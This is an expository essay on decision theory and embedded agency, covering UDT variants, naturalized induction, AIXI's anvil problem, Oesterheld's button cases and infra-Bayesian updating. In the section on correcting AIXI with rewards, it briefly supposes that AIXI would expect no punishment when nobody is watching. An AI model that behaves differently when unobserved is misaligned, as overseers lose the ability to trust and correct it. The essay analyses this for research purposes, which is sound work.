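Demski considers a compromise called Eventual Learning. At time $t$, the agent applies UDT with the credences it would have had at an earlier time $f(t)$ if it had been updating, where $f(t)$ grows without limit. Suppose $f(t)=t/2$ and the coin lands tails in week 100. The agent keeps paying until week 200, when its working prior takes the toss into account. It can still profit from muggings based on recent tosses, and it eventually ignores Lizard World. Demski offers this rule to show what UDT lacks, but doesn't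 endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

The natural objection is that every such compromise brings back dynamic inconsistency, so the agent will want to change itself into one that never updates. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched results for several versions of UDT about when agents that follow them keep their properties over time.

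Demski also argues that an agent can have reason not to trust its prior. Suppose the designers of an AI system want it to use the human prior, and have two candidates for what that prior is. If acting on a mixture of the two could lead to a catastrophe by the standards of one of them, the designers would want the system to find out which is right and use that one. People are in a similar position, because they don't know exactly what their own prior is. Demski concludes that choosing a prior for UDT requires a standard for probabilities that goes beyond accuracy.

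### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski proposed such a standard in *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), which develops ideas from Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author. His example is a powerful AI system that has to learn whether people value rainbows or puppies. It gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half and will soon observe which is true. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

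UDT works well if each hypothesis is used to value outcomes only in the world where it is true. Making whatever people turn out to value is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth 50.

The trouble comes from hypotheses that Demski calls nosy neighbours, on which people also care about what happens in the other possible world. If they care about both worlds equally, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while making what people turn out to value is still worth 95. The UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after observing that people value puppies.

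Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Among the policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than this, it selects the one with the greatest product of gains,

$$\prod_i\big(\mathbf{E}[U\mid H_i,\pi]-\mathbf{E}[U\mid H_i,\pi_0]\big),$$

where $H_i$ are the hypotheses and $\pi_0$ is the updating agent's policy. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. In the second puppy example, any extra rainbows come at the expense of puppies, so no policy benefits both hypotheses. The agent can't switch to making only rainbows, and people who value puppies do as well as they would with an updating agent.

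By the complete class theorem, the chosen policy still maximizes expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior, which represents the agent's beliefs. In the example, the fair prior gives the rainbow hypothesis a weight of 9/19, because 9/19 × 100 equals 10/19 × 90. If puppies were worth only 50, the weight would be 1/3 on the same evidence. So the fair prior depends on utilities, as updating does in infra-Bayesian theories. A separate core could supply the honest prior and leave the fair one to the decision system.

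A commenter thought that always making rainbows was correct in the second example, because people who care about both worlds equally have no reason to mind which one they are in and should want whatever takes fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would follow if an even mixture of the two hypotheses were the best description of what people want. But he thinks that people have true values that they don't yet know, and that an agent shouldn't sacrifice those values completely just because its prior gave some weight to others. Someone who doubts that such values exist will find the commenter's reasoning more natural.

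Demski also admits a technical weakness. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values, any change that helps one harms the other, so the product of gains is always zero. The agent is then indifferent between the updating agent's policy and one that would benefit every other hypothesis. With a very broad set of hypotheses, there may be no improvements.

The method's treatment of counterfactual mugging depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses money under tails, so the agent refuses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under it, so the agent pays. Demski suggests giving more weight to gains under more probable hypotheses, which makes the result less sensitive to the division. But no such weights would make the agent pay in the first case, because paying loses money under tails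 whatever weight that hypothesis has. Someone still has to decide which possibilities can have their losses offset by gains in others, and the agent's evidence doesn't settle that.

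## How an agent finds itself in a physical model of the world

Sleeping Beauty knows which body is hers but not what day it is. An agent that describes the world in purely physical terms also has to work out which body is its own. Its world model specifies where the particles are and how they move, but its data are colours, sounds or bits. Until the agent connects some of the particles with its data, its observations can't count for or against the model.

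Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* gives this problem its name. An agent that solves it learns well from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world. Bensinger divides the problem into smaller ones, such as choosing a formal language for the hypotheses, deciding how exotic the physics may be, setting a prior over the links between data and physical things, and taking account of the agent's own existence.

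An agent that predicts its own actions along with the rest of the world still has the problem of finding itself in a physical model. The joint models in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* predict a stream of actions and observations, so whoever builds one has already decided which physical events count as actions and which as observations.

### Cai and the tiles

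Bensinger introduced the problem in a series of LessWrong posts in 2013 and 2014, using an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai sees four patches of colour at a time, each cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY. It believes that it is the black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid, whose tiles are white, grey or black and change by fixed rules. It also believes that the four patches represent the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

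A hypothesis about the tiles alone doesn't predict any colours. Cai also needs a bridge hypothesis, which links physical states in its world model to its own observations. Bensinger gives two combinations of physics and bridge that fit everything Cai has seen. Applying their rules once more gives different predictions for the next four patches.

| | Rules for the tiles | Bridge | Next patches |
|---|---|---|---|
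| Hypothesis A | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with exceptions that turn some white tiles black and some black tiles white | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | CYCM |
| Hypothesis B | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | CMCM |

Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge than hypothesis B but more complex physics, so which one Cai's prior favors depends on how much each kind of simplicity counts. Suppose A's physics takes 40 bits to write down and its bridge takes 5, while B's physics takes 30 and its bridge takes 12. With Solomonoff's weights, B starts out eight times as probable as A. If each bit of the bridge counted double, A would start out sixteen times as probable as B.

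Bensinger points out that tolerating very complicated bridges and insisting on very simple ones both lead to absurd results. An agent that tolerates complicated bridges can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience, while one that insists on simple bridges will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

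A designer could avoid the trade-off by giving the agent one fixed bridge. But the designer would have to be certain how the agent's data arise from physics, and the bridge would become wrong if someone damaged or upgraded the agent's hardware. People had to discover their own bridges, and they made mistakes along the way, such as Aristotle's belief that the brain existed to cool the blood.

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger doubts that an agent could do without the bridge even if it understood itself completely, although its data are physical events too. An agent needs one process that gathers data and another that the data can correct. Even if it knows that both are made of atoms, they have different functions, so something has to translate between them. Without a translation, Cai would go on collecting colours and never change its mind about the tiles.

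This argument shows that the agent needs a translation rule, but the rule need not be a separate kind of hypothesis. In Solomonoff induction, a program that simulates a physical world must also contain instructions for printing the agent's data. Those instructions are the translation rule, so the program's length already includes both the rule and the physics. Solomonoff induction leaves out something else, which becomes important when the agent acts.

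### The anvil problem

Bensinger imagines AIXI, given a robot body and rewarded for scientific discoveries, dropping an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments Bensinger was developing, calls this the anvil problem.

AIXI could learn a lot about its own hardware, for example from a scanner that reads the state of its transistors. But the formula for its next action contains a maximum over actions for every later cycle, including those after an anvil has destroyed its hardware, so AIXI plans as if the same search will always choose its actions. None of its hypotheses about the environment can change that assumption. It also can't consider a complete description of itself, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute what AIXI does.

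Bensinger also argued that AIXI can't learn to expect death. Death would end its percepts, and a program that predicts all the percepts so far and then stops is longer than the same program without the instruction to stop. AIXI would therefore always give more weight to the program that doesn't stop.

This goes a little too far, because AIXI does have credences about its own death. In its mixture, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as AIXI's credence that no percept will arrive, which means that it is about to die. They prove that an agent with such credences acts exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. However, AIXI learns about death in a peculiar way.

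Suppose AIXI gives equal credence to two environments. They produce the same percepts, but one also has a 10% chance of killing AIXI in each cycle. If AIXI survives 20 cycles, its credence in the deadly environment falls from 0.5 to 0.11, and its estimate of the chance of dying in the next cycle falls from 5% to 1.1%. Martin and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this estimate approaches zero along the path AIXI actually takes, even if the danger is real.

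Each of these updates is correct, and an observer with the same prior would respond to AIXI's survival in the same way. But the observer would also learn from AIXI's death, and AIXI never receives that evidence.

However, AIXI need not conclude that it is immortal. It stops believing that a danger is fatal only after it has faced that danger. If it has always kept away from a cliff, its experience fits equally well with a world where jumping is fatal and one where it isn't, so it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

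People have never experienced their own deaths, but they have seen others die and think of themselves as the same kind of thing. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that AIXI can't reason like this. It can predict what an anvil does to a human brain or to another robot, but none of its hypotheses makes its own reasoning depend on a similar object.

A reader of that post suggested a case where AIXI might do better. Suppose it runs on several machines that are in different cities and share their data. Whenever someone destroys one, AIXI stops getting percepts from that city and its actions there stop having any effect. It could then infer that losing all the machines would leave it with no percepts and no influence, which is close enough to understanding death for most purposes. The reader accepted that AIXI might still behave irrationally about other changes to itself, such as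 cutting the cables between the machines. That would split it into several agents, but AIXI is defined as a single agent.

Another reader said that his children would have killed themselves by making this kind of mistake if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed that a realistic view of oneself isn't enough for safety, and that the important question is whether AIXI would ever grow out of the mistake.

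### Correcting a belief with rewards

The simplest repair is to change AIXI's rewards without changing its beliefs. A programmer could punish AIXI slightly whenever it moves towards a cliff, and AIXI would learn to keep away.

Bensinger sees three difficulties. AIXI would learn to avoid only the dangers the programmer notices, which may not be all of them. It might suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, and jump to find out. It would also notice that punishments come only when the programmer's hand is near the button, and would expect none when nobody is watching. Stronger punishments, or a period of simulated hell before AIXI's life begins, would give it new false beliefs that might affect its behaviour elsewhere.

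Martin and colleagues' results give another reason to keep the two repairs separate. Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 in each of its ten remaining cycles. Staying alive is worth 5 and death is worth 0, so it stays alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing for an agent that is certain to survive. But for AIXI, staying alive is now worth −5 while death is still worth 0, so it will jump off the cliff if it can. Martin and colleagues prove this reversal for a version of AIXI that already knows its environment, so ignorance of the environment isn't the cause. AIXI's formula fixes the value of death at zero, although how bad death is should depend on the agent's goals.

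Some of AIXI's critics would give it different goals. One reader of Bensinger's post argued, roughly, that a designer who defines an agent's utility over its percepts has already lost, and should define it over a world model instead. The agent could then find itself in the model like any other object, and it would have a reason to care what happens after its death. But someone still has to specify how a program finds the agent in an arbitrary model, and another reader had no idea where to begin.

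Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring have proposed a model that completely removes the boundary between agent and environment. Their agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

### Oesterheld's buttons

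A wrong bridge can also mislead an agent that is in no physical danger. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld argued that naturalized induction is a problem for both EDT and CDT, because their recommendations can depend on which physical processes the agent counts as itself.

Suppose an agent starts with five world models and gives each a credence of 0.2. It then makes an observation. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that makes this observation. The agent rules out these three worlds and raises its credence in each of the other two to 0.5. To do this, it must know which arrangements of matter are agents and what they observe.

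Oesterheld's problem "One Button Per World" is a case where this is unclear. Two possible worlds have equal prior probability, and only one is real. Each contains an agent in a room with a button, and the two agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility in world 1 and destroys 50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 would be you.

If the agent in world 2 would also be you, your observations fit both worlds, and pressing has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5. If the agent in world 2 would be someone else, you can infer from your own existence that world 1 is real, and pressing has an expected value of 1. EDT and CDT agree in both cases, so the right choice depends on the bridge.

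In "One Button Per Agent", both agents live in the same world. The first agent's button creates 1, and the second agent's destroys 50. The table shows how much better or worse pressing is than not pressing, assuming that the two agents always make the same choice.

| | The second agent might be you | The second agent can't be you |
|---|---|---|
| One Button Per World, EDT or CDT | −24.5 | 1 |
| One Button Per Agent, CDT | −24.5 | 1 |
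| One Button Per Agent, EDT | −49 | −49 |

As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, EDT takes the other agent's choice into account whether or not she is you, while CDT does so only if you might be the one making it. So CDT depends on the bridge here, but EDT doesn't.

An agent that is unsure about the bridge could try to treat it like any other uncertain fact. Let $r$ be your credence that the agent in world 2 would be you. World 2 then keeps only a fraction $r$ of its prior weight after you update on your existence, and pressing in One Button Per World is worth

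$$\frac{1-50r}{1+r}.$$

This is positive only if $r$ is below 0.02, so you should press only if you are at least 98% sure that the agent in world 2 would be someone else.

### Whether there is a fact to be uncertain about

Oesterheld doubts that $r$ is a credence in anything. He suspects that statements about which algorithm a physical process runs can't be objectively true or false, because there seems to be no way to test them. Two programs can sort a list in quite different ways and always give the same output, and Oesterheld thinks they may differ in whatever matters for being a particular agent. Saying that a process runs a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output would miss any such difference.

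The doubt affects only some bridge hypotheses. Cai can test its two hypotheses by looking at the next western tile, which one predicts will be yellow and the other magenta. In One Button Per World, the agents in both worlds would have the same observations, so neither could learn by observation whether the other counts as herself. The case resembles the dispute between halfers and thirders, which also remains when both sides agree about all the physical facts.

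A commenter objected that if no fact determines whether an algorithm exists, then no fact determines whether agents exist, and no decision theory can be objectively correct. Oesterheld agreed that this might follow to some extent, and compared decision theories to priors and axioms, which people also have to adopt without proof. The commenter replied that a starting point can be true even if nobody can prove it. That seems right, but it doesn't help an agent decide which starting point to adopt.

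With infra-Bayesian physicalism, Vanessa Kosoy tries to define mathematically which programs a physical world runs. Oesterheld instead looked for a decision theory that can be applied without knowing this.

### Pretending to exist in every world

Oesterheld calls his proposal LZEDT, the logical-zombie variant of EDT. The agent adds an imaginary copy of itself to every world model. The copy is called a "zombie" because it isn't physical and has no effect on anything. Oesterheld takes the term from earlier work by Benja Fallenstein. The agent then reasons as if it were certain to be this copy. Since every world now contains the copy, the agent can't rule out a world on the grounds that it doesn't exist there. It evaluates an act by how the contents of the physical worlds correlate with the copy's choice.

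In One Button Per Agent, the agent doesn't press, because if it did, both physical agents would probably press too. It also pays in counterfactual mugging. It doesn't have to decide which physical process it is, since only the correlations matter. A world that contains only rocks doesn't affect its choice, because nothing there varies with what it chooses.

One Button Per World shows the drawback: an agent that follows LZEDT refuses to press even if the agent in world 2 obviously isn't an instance of it and only happens to make the same choice. Suppose the button in world 1 created 49 instead of 1. Under the prior, pressing would be worth 0.5 × 49 − 0.5 × 50 = −0.5, so the agent would still refuse. It would give up a gain of 49 in the real world to prevent a loss in a world that ordinary reasoning about its own existence would rule out.

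This is similar to Demski's complaint about Lizard World, but here the agent fails to update even on the fact that it exists. Oesterheld found this often counterintuitive and was unsure what to make of his proposal. He also suggested keeping ordinary EDT and having the agent count anything that could be itself as itself. This would lead to the same refusal in One Button Per World, but because of the agent's beliefs about where it might be.

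The same device doesn't work for CDT, because the imaginary copy causes nothing. A CDT agent that identified with the copy would be indifferent between all acts. To see a reason to do anything, a CDT agent has to believe that it might be some physical thing.

When Oesterheld published the proposal, Wei Dai commented that the original UDT already handled naturalized induction in this way and asked what LZEDT added. Oesterheld answered that he thought it was equivalent to the most natural evidential theory of that family. He had reached it by working on the problem of bridges, whereas others had abandoned EDT for reasons he didn't share.

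### Whether UDT removes the problem

Dai had argued with Bensinger and Yudkowsky about this in 2014, asking whether Bensinger was writing at length about a problem that UDT had already solved.

Dai starts from the observation that mathematical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem lets us predict that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. A decision procedure's output for a given input is also a mathematical fact, so an agent can ask what would happen in each universe it cares about if its procedure gave a certain output. The agent may be unsure whether some object in a universe runs the procedure, just as we may be unsure whether a certain computer is really searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem. Any intelligent system that applies mathematics to the physical world has to handle such uncertainty, so in Dai's view the agent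 needs no special hypotheses about the link between physics and its own experience.

Yudkowsky replied that UDT might solve one aspect of the bridge problem, which he found exciting, but that much of naturalized induction remained:

- UDT doesn't specify a prior over universes.
- It doesn't explain how to find the processes in a universe that match the agent's own computation, because nobody has built the mathematical intuition module that is supposed to do this.
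- An agent smaller than its world can't simulate every atom, so it needs models that connect the laws of physics with larger objects such as tables.
- An agent made of parts needs to reason about changing those parts.
- Nothing in nature fixes in advance which physical events count as the agent's senses.

They disagreed most sharply about the last point. Dai saw no difficulty, because a separate component could encode whatever the sensors detect and pass it to UDT in a fixed format. Yudkowsky asked what happens when an agent gains a new sensor. If its policy covers camera images and it then acquires a thermometer, the policy has no entries for temperatures. The agent could treat the upgrade as building a successor with a different policy. But then it has to trust the successor, and Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to prove that a successor with the same logic will reason correctly.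 An agent with bridge hypotheses seems better off, because it could decide to treat any event in its memory as an observation and update on it.

Dai also thought that reducing a problem to another one that researchers have to solve anyway counts as solving it. He thought a good theory of logical uncertainty might supply the models of larger objects and the reasoning about oneself. Yudkowsky compared this to expecting the development of probability theory to produce the one correct prior. Bensinger added that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or leads to some important insight. For example, one could merge every problem about building a safe AI system into the single problem of choosing its utility function without getting any closer to a solution.

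One can test Dai's reduction by this standard on One Button Per World. A UDT agent doesn't need to ask whether the agent in world 2 is itself. It needs to estimate how much its policy changes the chance that the agent in world 2 presses the button. If that change is $d$, pressing has a value of

$$\tfrac12\cdot1-\tfrac12\cdot50d,$$

which is positive only if $d$ is below 0.02. This is the same threshold as before, but $d$ measures dependence and can take any value between 0 and 1, while $r$ was a credence in a fact about identity that may not exist. That is a real improvement, and it meets Oesterheld's doubt. Whether $d$ is easier to estimate than $r$ is less clear, because the module that has to estimate it still faces the five-and-ten problem.

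### Which parts a separate core could handle

Cai's choice between its two hypotheses looks purely epistemic. It depends on a prior and the colours Cai sees next, and would be the same whether Cai preferred black tiles or white ones. Choosing a prior over bridges is difficult, but so is choosing a prior over physical laws, and neither seems to need a theory of decision. Most items on Yudkowsky's list are similar. Whatever decision theory an agent follows, it needs a prior over universes and some way to reason about tables without simulating their atoms.

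A core could also estimate how likely an anvil is to destroy the agent, if it can describe the agent as an object like any other. The decision system would determine how bad that would be. But the decision system can't rely on the core to correct its own mistakes here. An agent can usually test a doubtful belief by experiment, and Good's theorem recommends doing so when the test is free. An agent that tests whether it can survive an anvil may be destroyed before it learns the result, so it has to rely on evidence about other things that resemble it.

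Self-identification depends more on the theory of choice. An agent that follows CDT needs a list of the physical things it might be. One that follows ordinary EDT needs such a list to update on its existence, but after that it needs only correlations. LZEDT and UDT need only an account of how the world varies with the agent's choice or policy. Listing what the agent might be and working out how the world varies with its choice or policy are different problems about the same physics, so someone who builds the core first may spend a great deal of effort on a problem that the decision system doesn't need solved.

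This gives some support to Garrabrant's proposal to work on decision theory and world models together, but only for the question of which physical processes are the agent. The answer doesn't depend on what the agent wants in any of these theories. If you cared about rainbows instead of buttons, the agent in world 2 would be just as similar to you.

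## Infra-Bayesian theories of belief and choice

An agent that has located itself in its world model still needs that model to be accurate, but an agent smaller than its world can't count on meeting the grain-of-truth condition. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for such agents. They presented it in a series of LessWrong posts, where Appel writes as Diffractor, starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of measures instead of a single prior and judges each policy by its worst result over that set. Its updating rule depends on its utilities, so the rule can't be part of a self-contained epistemic core.

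### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) describes how a Bayesian agent can fail when the truth lies outside its hypotheses. The agent assumes that a coin's tosses are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and that every bias is equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, its credence in heads on the next toss is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose the tosses come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, sixteen heads. After these 31 tosses the agent has seen 21 heads, so its credence in heads is 22/33, or two thirds, but the next 32 tosses are all tails. At the end of every run, the agent favors the side that just came up and the next run is all the other side, so it never settles on a good approximation.

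Errors about one part of the world can also make beliefs about another part less accurate. In Filan's interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy considers a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered bits do something the agent hasn't thought of. A hypothesis that is right about the even bits loses credence if it predicts the odd ones badly, so the agent may never learn the rule.

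Kosoy solves this by letting a hypothesis leave the odd bits unspecified. In an earlier interview with Filan, in 2021, she gave the example of the hypothesis that every even bit is 0. A single probability distribution would also have to assign probabilities to the odd bits. Infra-Bayesianism instead represents the hypothesis by the set of all distributions that make every even bit certain to be 0, including some whose odd bits no computer could generate. An agent can have many hypotheses of this kind and divide ordinary credences among them. Economists call uncertainty without a definite probability Knightian, and they used sets of distributions to represent it long before Kosoy and Appel did.

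With a set $B$ of measures, the agent picks the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_\pi\min_{\mu\in B}\mathbf{E}_\mu[u\mid\pi].$$

If the real world is in $B$, the agent's expected utility is at least this large. Averaging the members of $B$ would lose this guarantee, because the average is a single distribution that may be far from the truth.

Gelb illustrates the difference with two bettors, Bob and Ingrid. Omega will ask Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, whatever he bets. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega is good at predicting both the answers and Bob's bets, and picks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid's set includes every way in which Omega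 might choose the question. For any bets she might plan, some member of the set gives her an expected loss, so she refuses to bet.

Bob could also escape these losses if his prior included the hypothesis that he tends to be asked whatever he will get wrong. Gelb thinks this would mean believing in an odd causal structure, but repeated losses would be good evidence for it. So the example shows the danger of leaving out a hypothesis, and a Bayesian need not leave this one out.

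### How updating comes to depend on utilities

A measure assigns weights to possible outcomes, as a probability distribution does, but the weights need not sum to 1. Suppose an agent's set contains two measures, A and B, over three outcomes.

| | Win | Lose | Not observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Measure B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The agent then observes that the outcome is "win or lose". It can take either a bet that pays 1 on "win" and 0 on "lose", or a sure sum $s$ between 0 and 1. The third column now represents a branch that didn't happen, and the agent's choice should agree with the plan it would have made beforehand.

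Suppose first that the unobserved branch was worth 0. The bet is then worth 0.4 under A and 0.1 under B, so its worst case is 0.1. The sure sum is worth $0.6s$ under A and $0.3s$ under B, so its worst case is $0.3s$. The agent prefers the bet if $0.1>0.3s$, which means $s$ is below 1/3.

Now suppose the unobserved branch was worth 1. The bet is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 under A and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 under B. The sure sum is worth $0.6s+0.4$ under A and $0.3s+0.7$ under B, and the value under A is lower whenever $s<1$. The agent therefore prefers the bet when $0.8>0.6s+0.4$, or $s<2/3$.

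The two thresholds are the chances of winning, given the observation, under B (0.1/0.3) and A (0.4/0.6). If the unobserved branch is worthless, B is the worse measure because it makes that branch more likely. If the branch is as good as possible, A is the worse measure for the sure sum because it makes the branch less likely. So the most the agent would give up for the bet doubles when the branch it knows didn't happen goes from worthless to as good as possible.

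This can't happen with a single prior. An even mixture of A and B gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.55. If the unobserved branch is worth $g$, the bet is worth $0.25+0.55g$ and the sure sum $0.45s+0.55g$. The $0.55g$ terms cancel, so the threshold is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, for every $g$.

One could try to keep utilities out of the update by updating each measure separately and then taking the worst case. The chance of winning would be 2/3 under A and 1/3 under B, so the threshold would always be 1/3. But the agent would break its own plans. Suppose the unobserved branch is worth 1 and the sure sum is 0.5. Before the observation, planning to bet guarantees an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for planning to take the sum. After updating each measure separately, the agent values the bet at only 1/3, so it takes the sum.

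Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this by including the value of the unobserved branch. Let $E[f,g]$ be the worst-case expected utility when the payoffs are $f$ if the observation occurs and $g$ if it doesn't. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After the observation, the value of $f$ is

$$\frac{E[f,g]-E[0,g]}{E[1,g]-E[0,g]}.$$

The subtraction and division rescale the values so that payoffs of 0 and 1 are still worth 0 and 1. In the example, the bet's value is (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 2/3 when $g$ is 1, and (0.1 − 0)/(0.3 − 0) = 1/3 when $g$ is 0. If the set contains only one probability distribution, $g$ cancels and the rule reduces to conditionalization.

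An agent can apply the rule by attaching a constant to each measure. After the observation, it removes the unobserved outcomes from the measure and adds their expected utility to the constant. If $g$ is 1, then before rescaling, A is left with weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and a constant of 0.4, and B with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and a constant of 0.7. Kosoy acknowledges in the 2022 interview with Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule, expressed as an ordering of policies.

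The constants also depend on what the agent would have done in the other branch. Kosoy and Appel's introduction gives an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

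| Says after heads | Says after tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that would have said "tails" after tails should say "tails" now, since that guarantees 0.5 instead of 0.25. But an agent that would have mistakenly said "heads" after tails should say "heads" now. If the agent forgot the other branch, it would be indifferent, because each answer is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

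Utilities also affect the agent's credences in hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel multiply the prior credence in each hypothesis by the denominator of the update rule, which takes the place of the probability of the observation. For the set containing A and B, the denominator is 0.3 if the unobserved branch is worth 0 and 0.6 if it is worth 1. Suppose the agent began with equal credence in this hypothesis and in a rival consisting of one distribution, under which the observation had probability 0.45. After the observation, its credence in the first hypothesis is 0.3/0.75 = 0.40 if the unobserved branch was worth 0, and 0.6/1.05 = 0.57 if it was worth 1. A hypothesis gets no weight if, under it, nothing the agent does can matter any more.

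### Predictors and impossible outcomes

Because the rule follows the agent's advance plan, it can recommend paying in counterfactual mugging. Newcomb's problem needs a further device, which Kosoy and Appel call the Nirvana trick. The agent's set contains one environment in which the being predicted that the agent would take one box and another in which it predicted both. In each environment, the agent gets an infinite reward if it proves the prediction wrong. The agent will never observe anything that counts against this assumption, because the being doesn't make mistakes.

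If the agent takes one box, it gets a million dollars in the environment where the predictor expected this and an infinite reward in the other, so its worst case is a million. If it takes both, its worst case is a thousand, so it takes one. Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that the infinite reward began as an ad hoc idea. She and Appel later found that they could represent an impossible event by an empty set of measures. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the agent's picture of the world no longer needs an invented reward.

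The trick fails if the boxes are transparent and the being fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take only that box. In the environment where the being predicted otherwise, the box is empty, so the agent can never prove the prediction wrong. Its worst case is a thousand dollars whatever it would do on seeing a full box, so it has no reason to prefer taking only that box. If there is a small chance that the being fills the box by mistake, the infinite reward becomes possible again and the agent makes the right choice.

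Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers repeated versions of these problems and includes a theorem about when the method works. The theorem requires pseudocausality, which means roughly that nothing depends on what the agent would do in circumstances with zero probability. One can defend this as a fairness condition, like Slepnev's. But the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem doesn't seem less fair than the original, so the condition may just reflect a limitation of the method.

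### Which computations the world runs

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel extended the theory to agents that describe the world in physical terms, without giving themselves a special place in it. Kosoy illustrates the problem this avoids with an AI system that has a towel over its camera. If the system's hypotheses are about its own inputs, "the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black" is only a little more complex than "the laws stay the same". If they are about the physical world, a law that referred to the camera would be very complex, because the camera is a complicated object with no special importance in physics.

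In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a joint belief about computations and physical states. Formally, it is a set of measures over pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ gives the output of every program and $x$ is a possible history of the physical universe. A hypothesis can express that the number on a screen will match a program's output, even if the agent knows neither. It needs no separate rule linking the physical world to the agent's observations, because the agent works out from the hypothesis where in the world its own program is running.

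The bridge transform does this by adding a third variable $\alpha$, the set of functions in $\Gamma$ that the physical facts leave open. If every function in $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the physical facts settle that output, and the world counts as running the program. A measure over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$, with $y$ always in $\alpha$, belongs to the transform of $\Theta$ if it passes the following test for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$.

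1. Replace each $y$ with $s(y)$.
2. Discard the cases where $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$.
3. Ignore $\alpha$ and check that the resulting measure over pairs belongs to $\Theta$.

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. A lamp is either green or red. It is green with probability 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if the output is 1.

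When the output is 0, $\alpha$ contains both outputs in the cases where the world doesn't run the program, so the test lets us change the output to 1 in those cases. The result has to fit what $\Theta$ allows for an output of 1, so those with a green lamp can have a total weight of at most 0.3. Those with a red lamp can have at most 0.2, because that is the probability of a red lamp when the output is 0. The cases where the world doesn't run the program therefore have a total weight of at most 0.5, so the world runs it with a probability of at least 0.5. The world would certainly run the program if the lamp were always green for 0 and always red for 1, but might not run it at all if the lamp's colour had nothing to do with the output.

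An agent can apply the same test to its own program. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares how the world would be if its program, given a red room as input, raised the left hand with how it would be if the program raised the right. If the two worlds differ completely, the hypothesis predicts that it will. The number of copies of the program makes no difference. Kosoy told Filan that she doesn't think this number is well defined, since one could ask whether a computer with thicker wires, or one that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, runs two copies.

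Kosoy points out that the transform degenerates if the hypothesis is an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the output 0, and the lamp is unrelated to the program. If the world sometimes failed to run the program, we could change some outputs from 1 to 0 under the test. That would raise the probability of 0 above 0.6, the value the hypothesis fixes. The transform therefore treats the world as always running the program, although nothing physical depends on the program.

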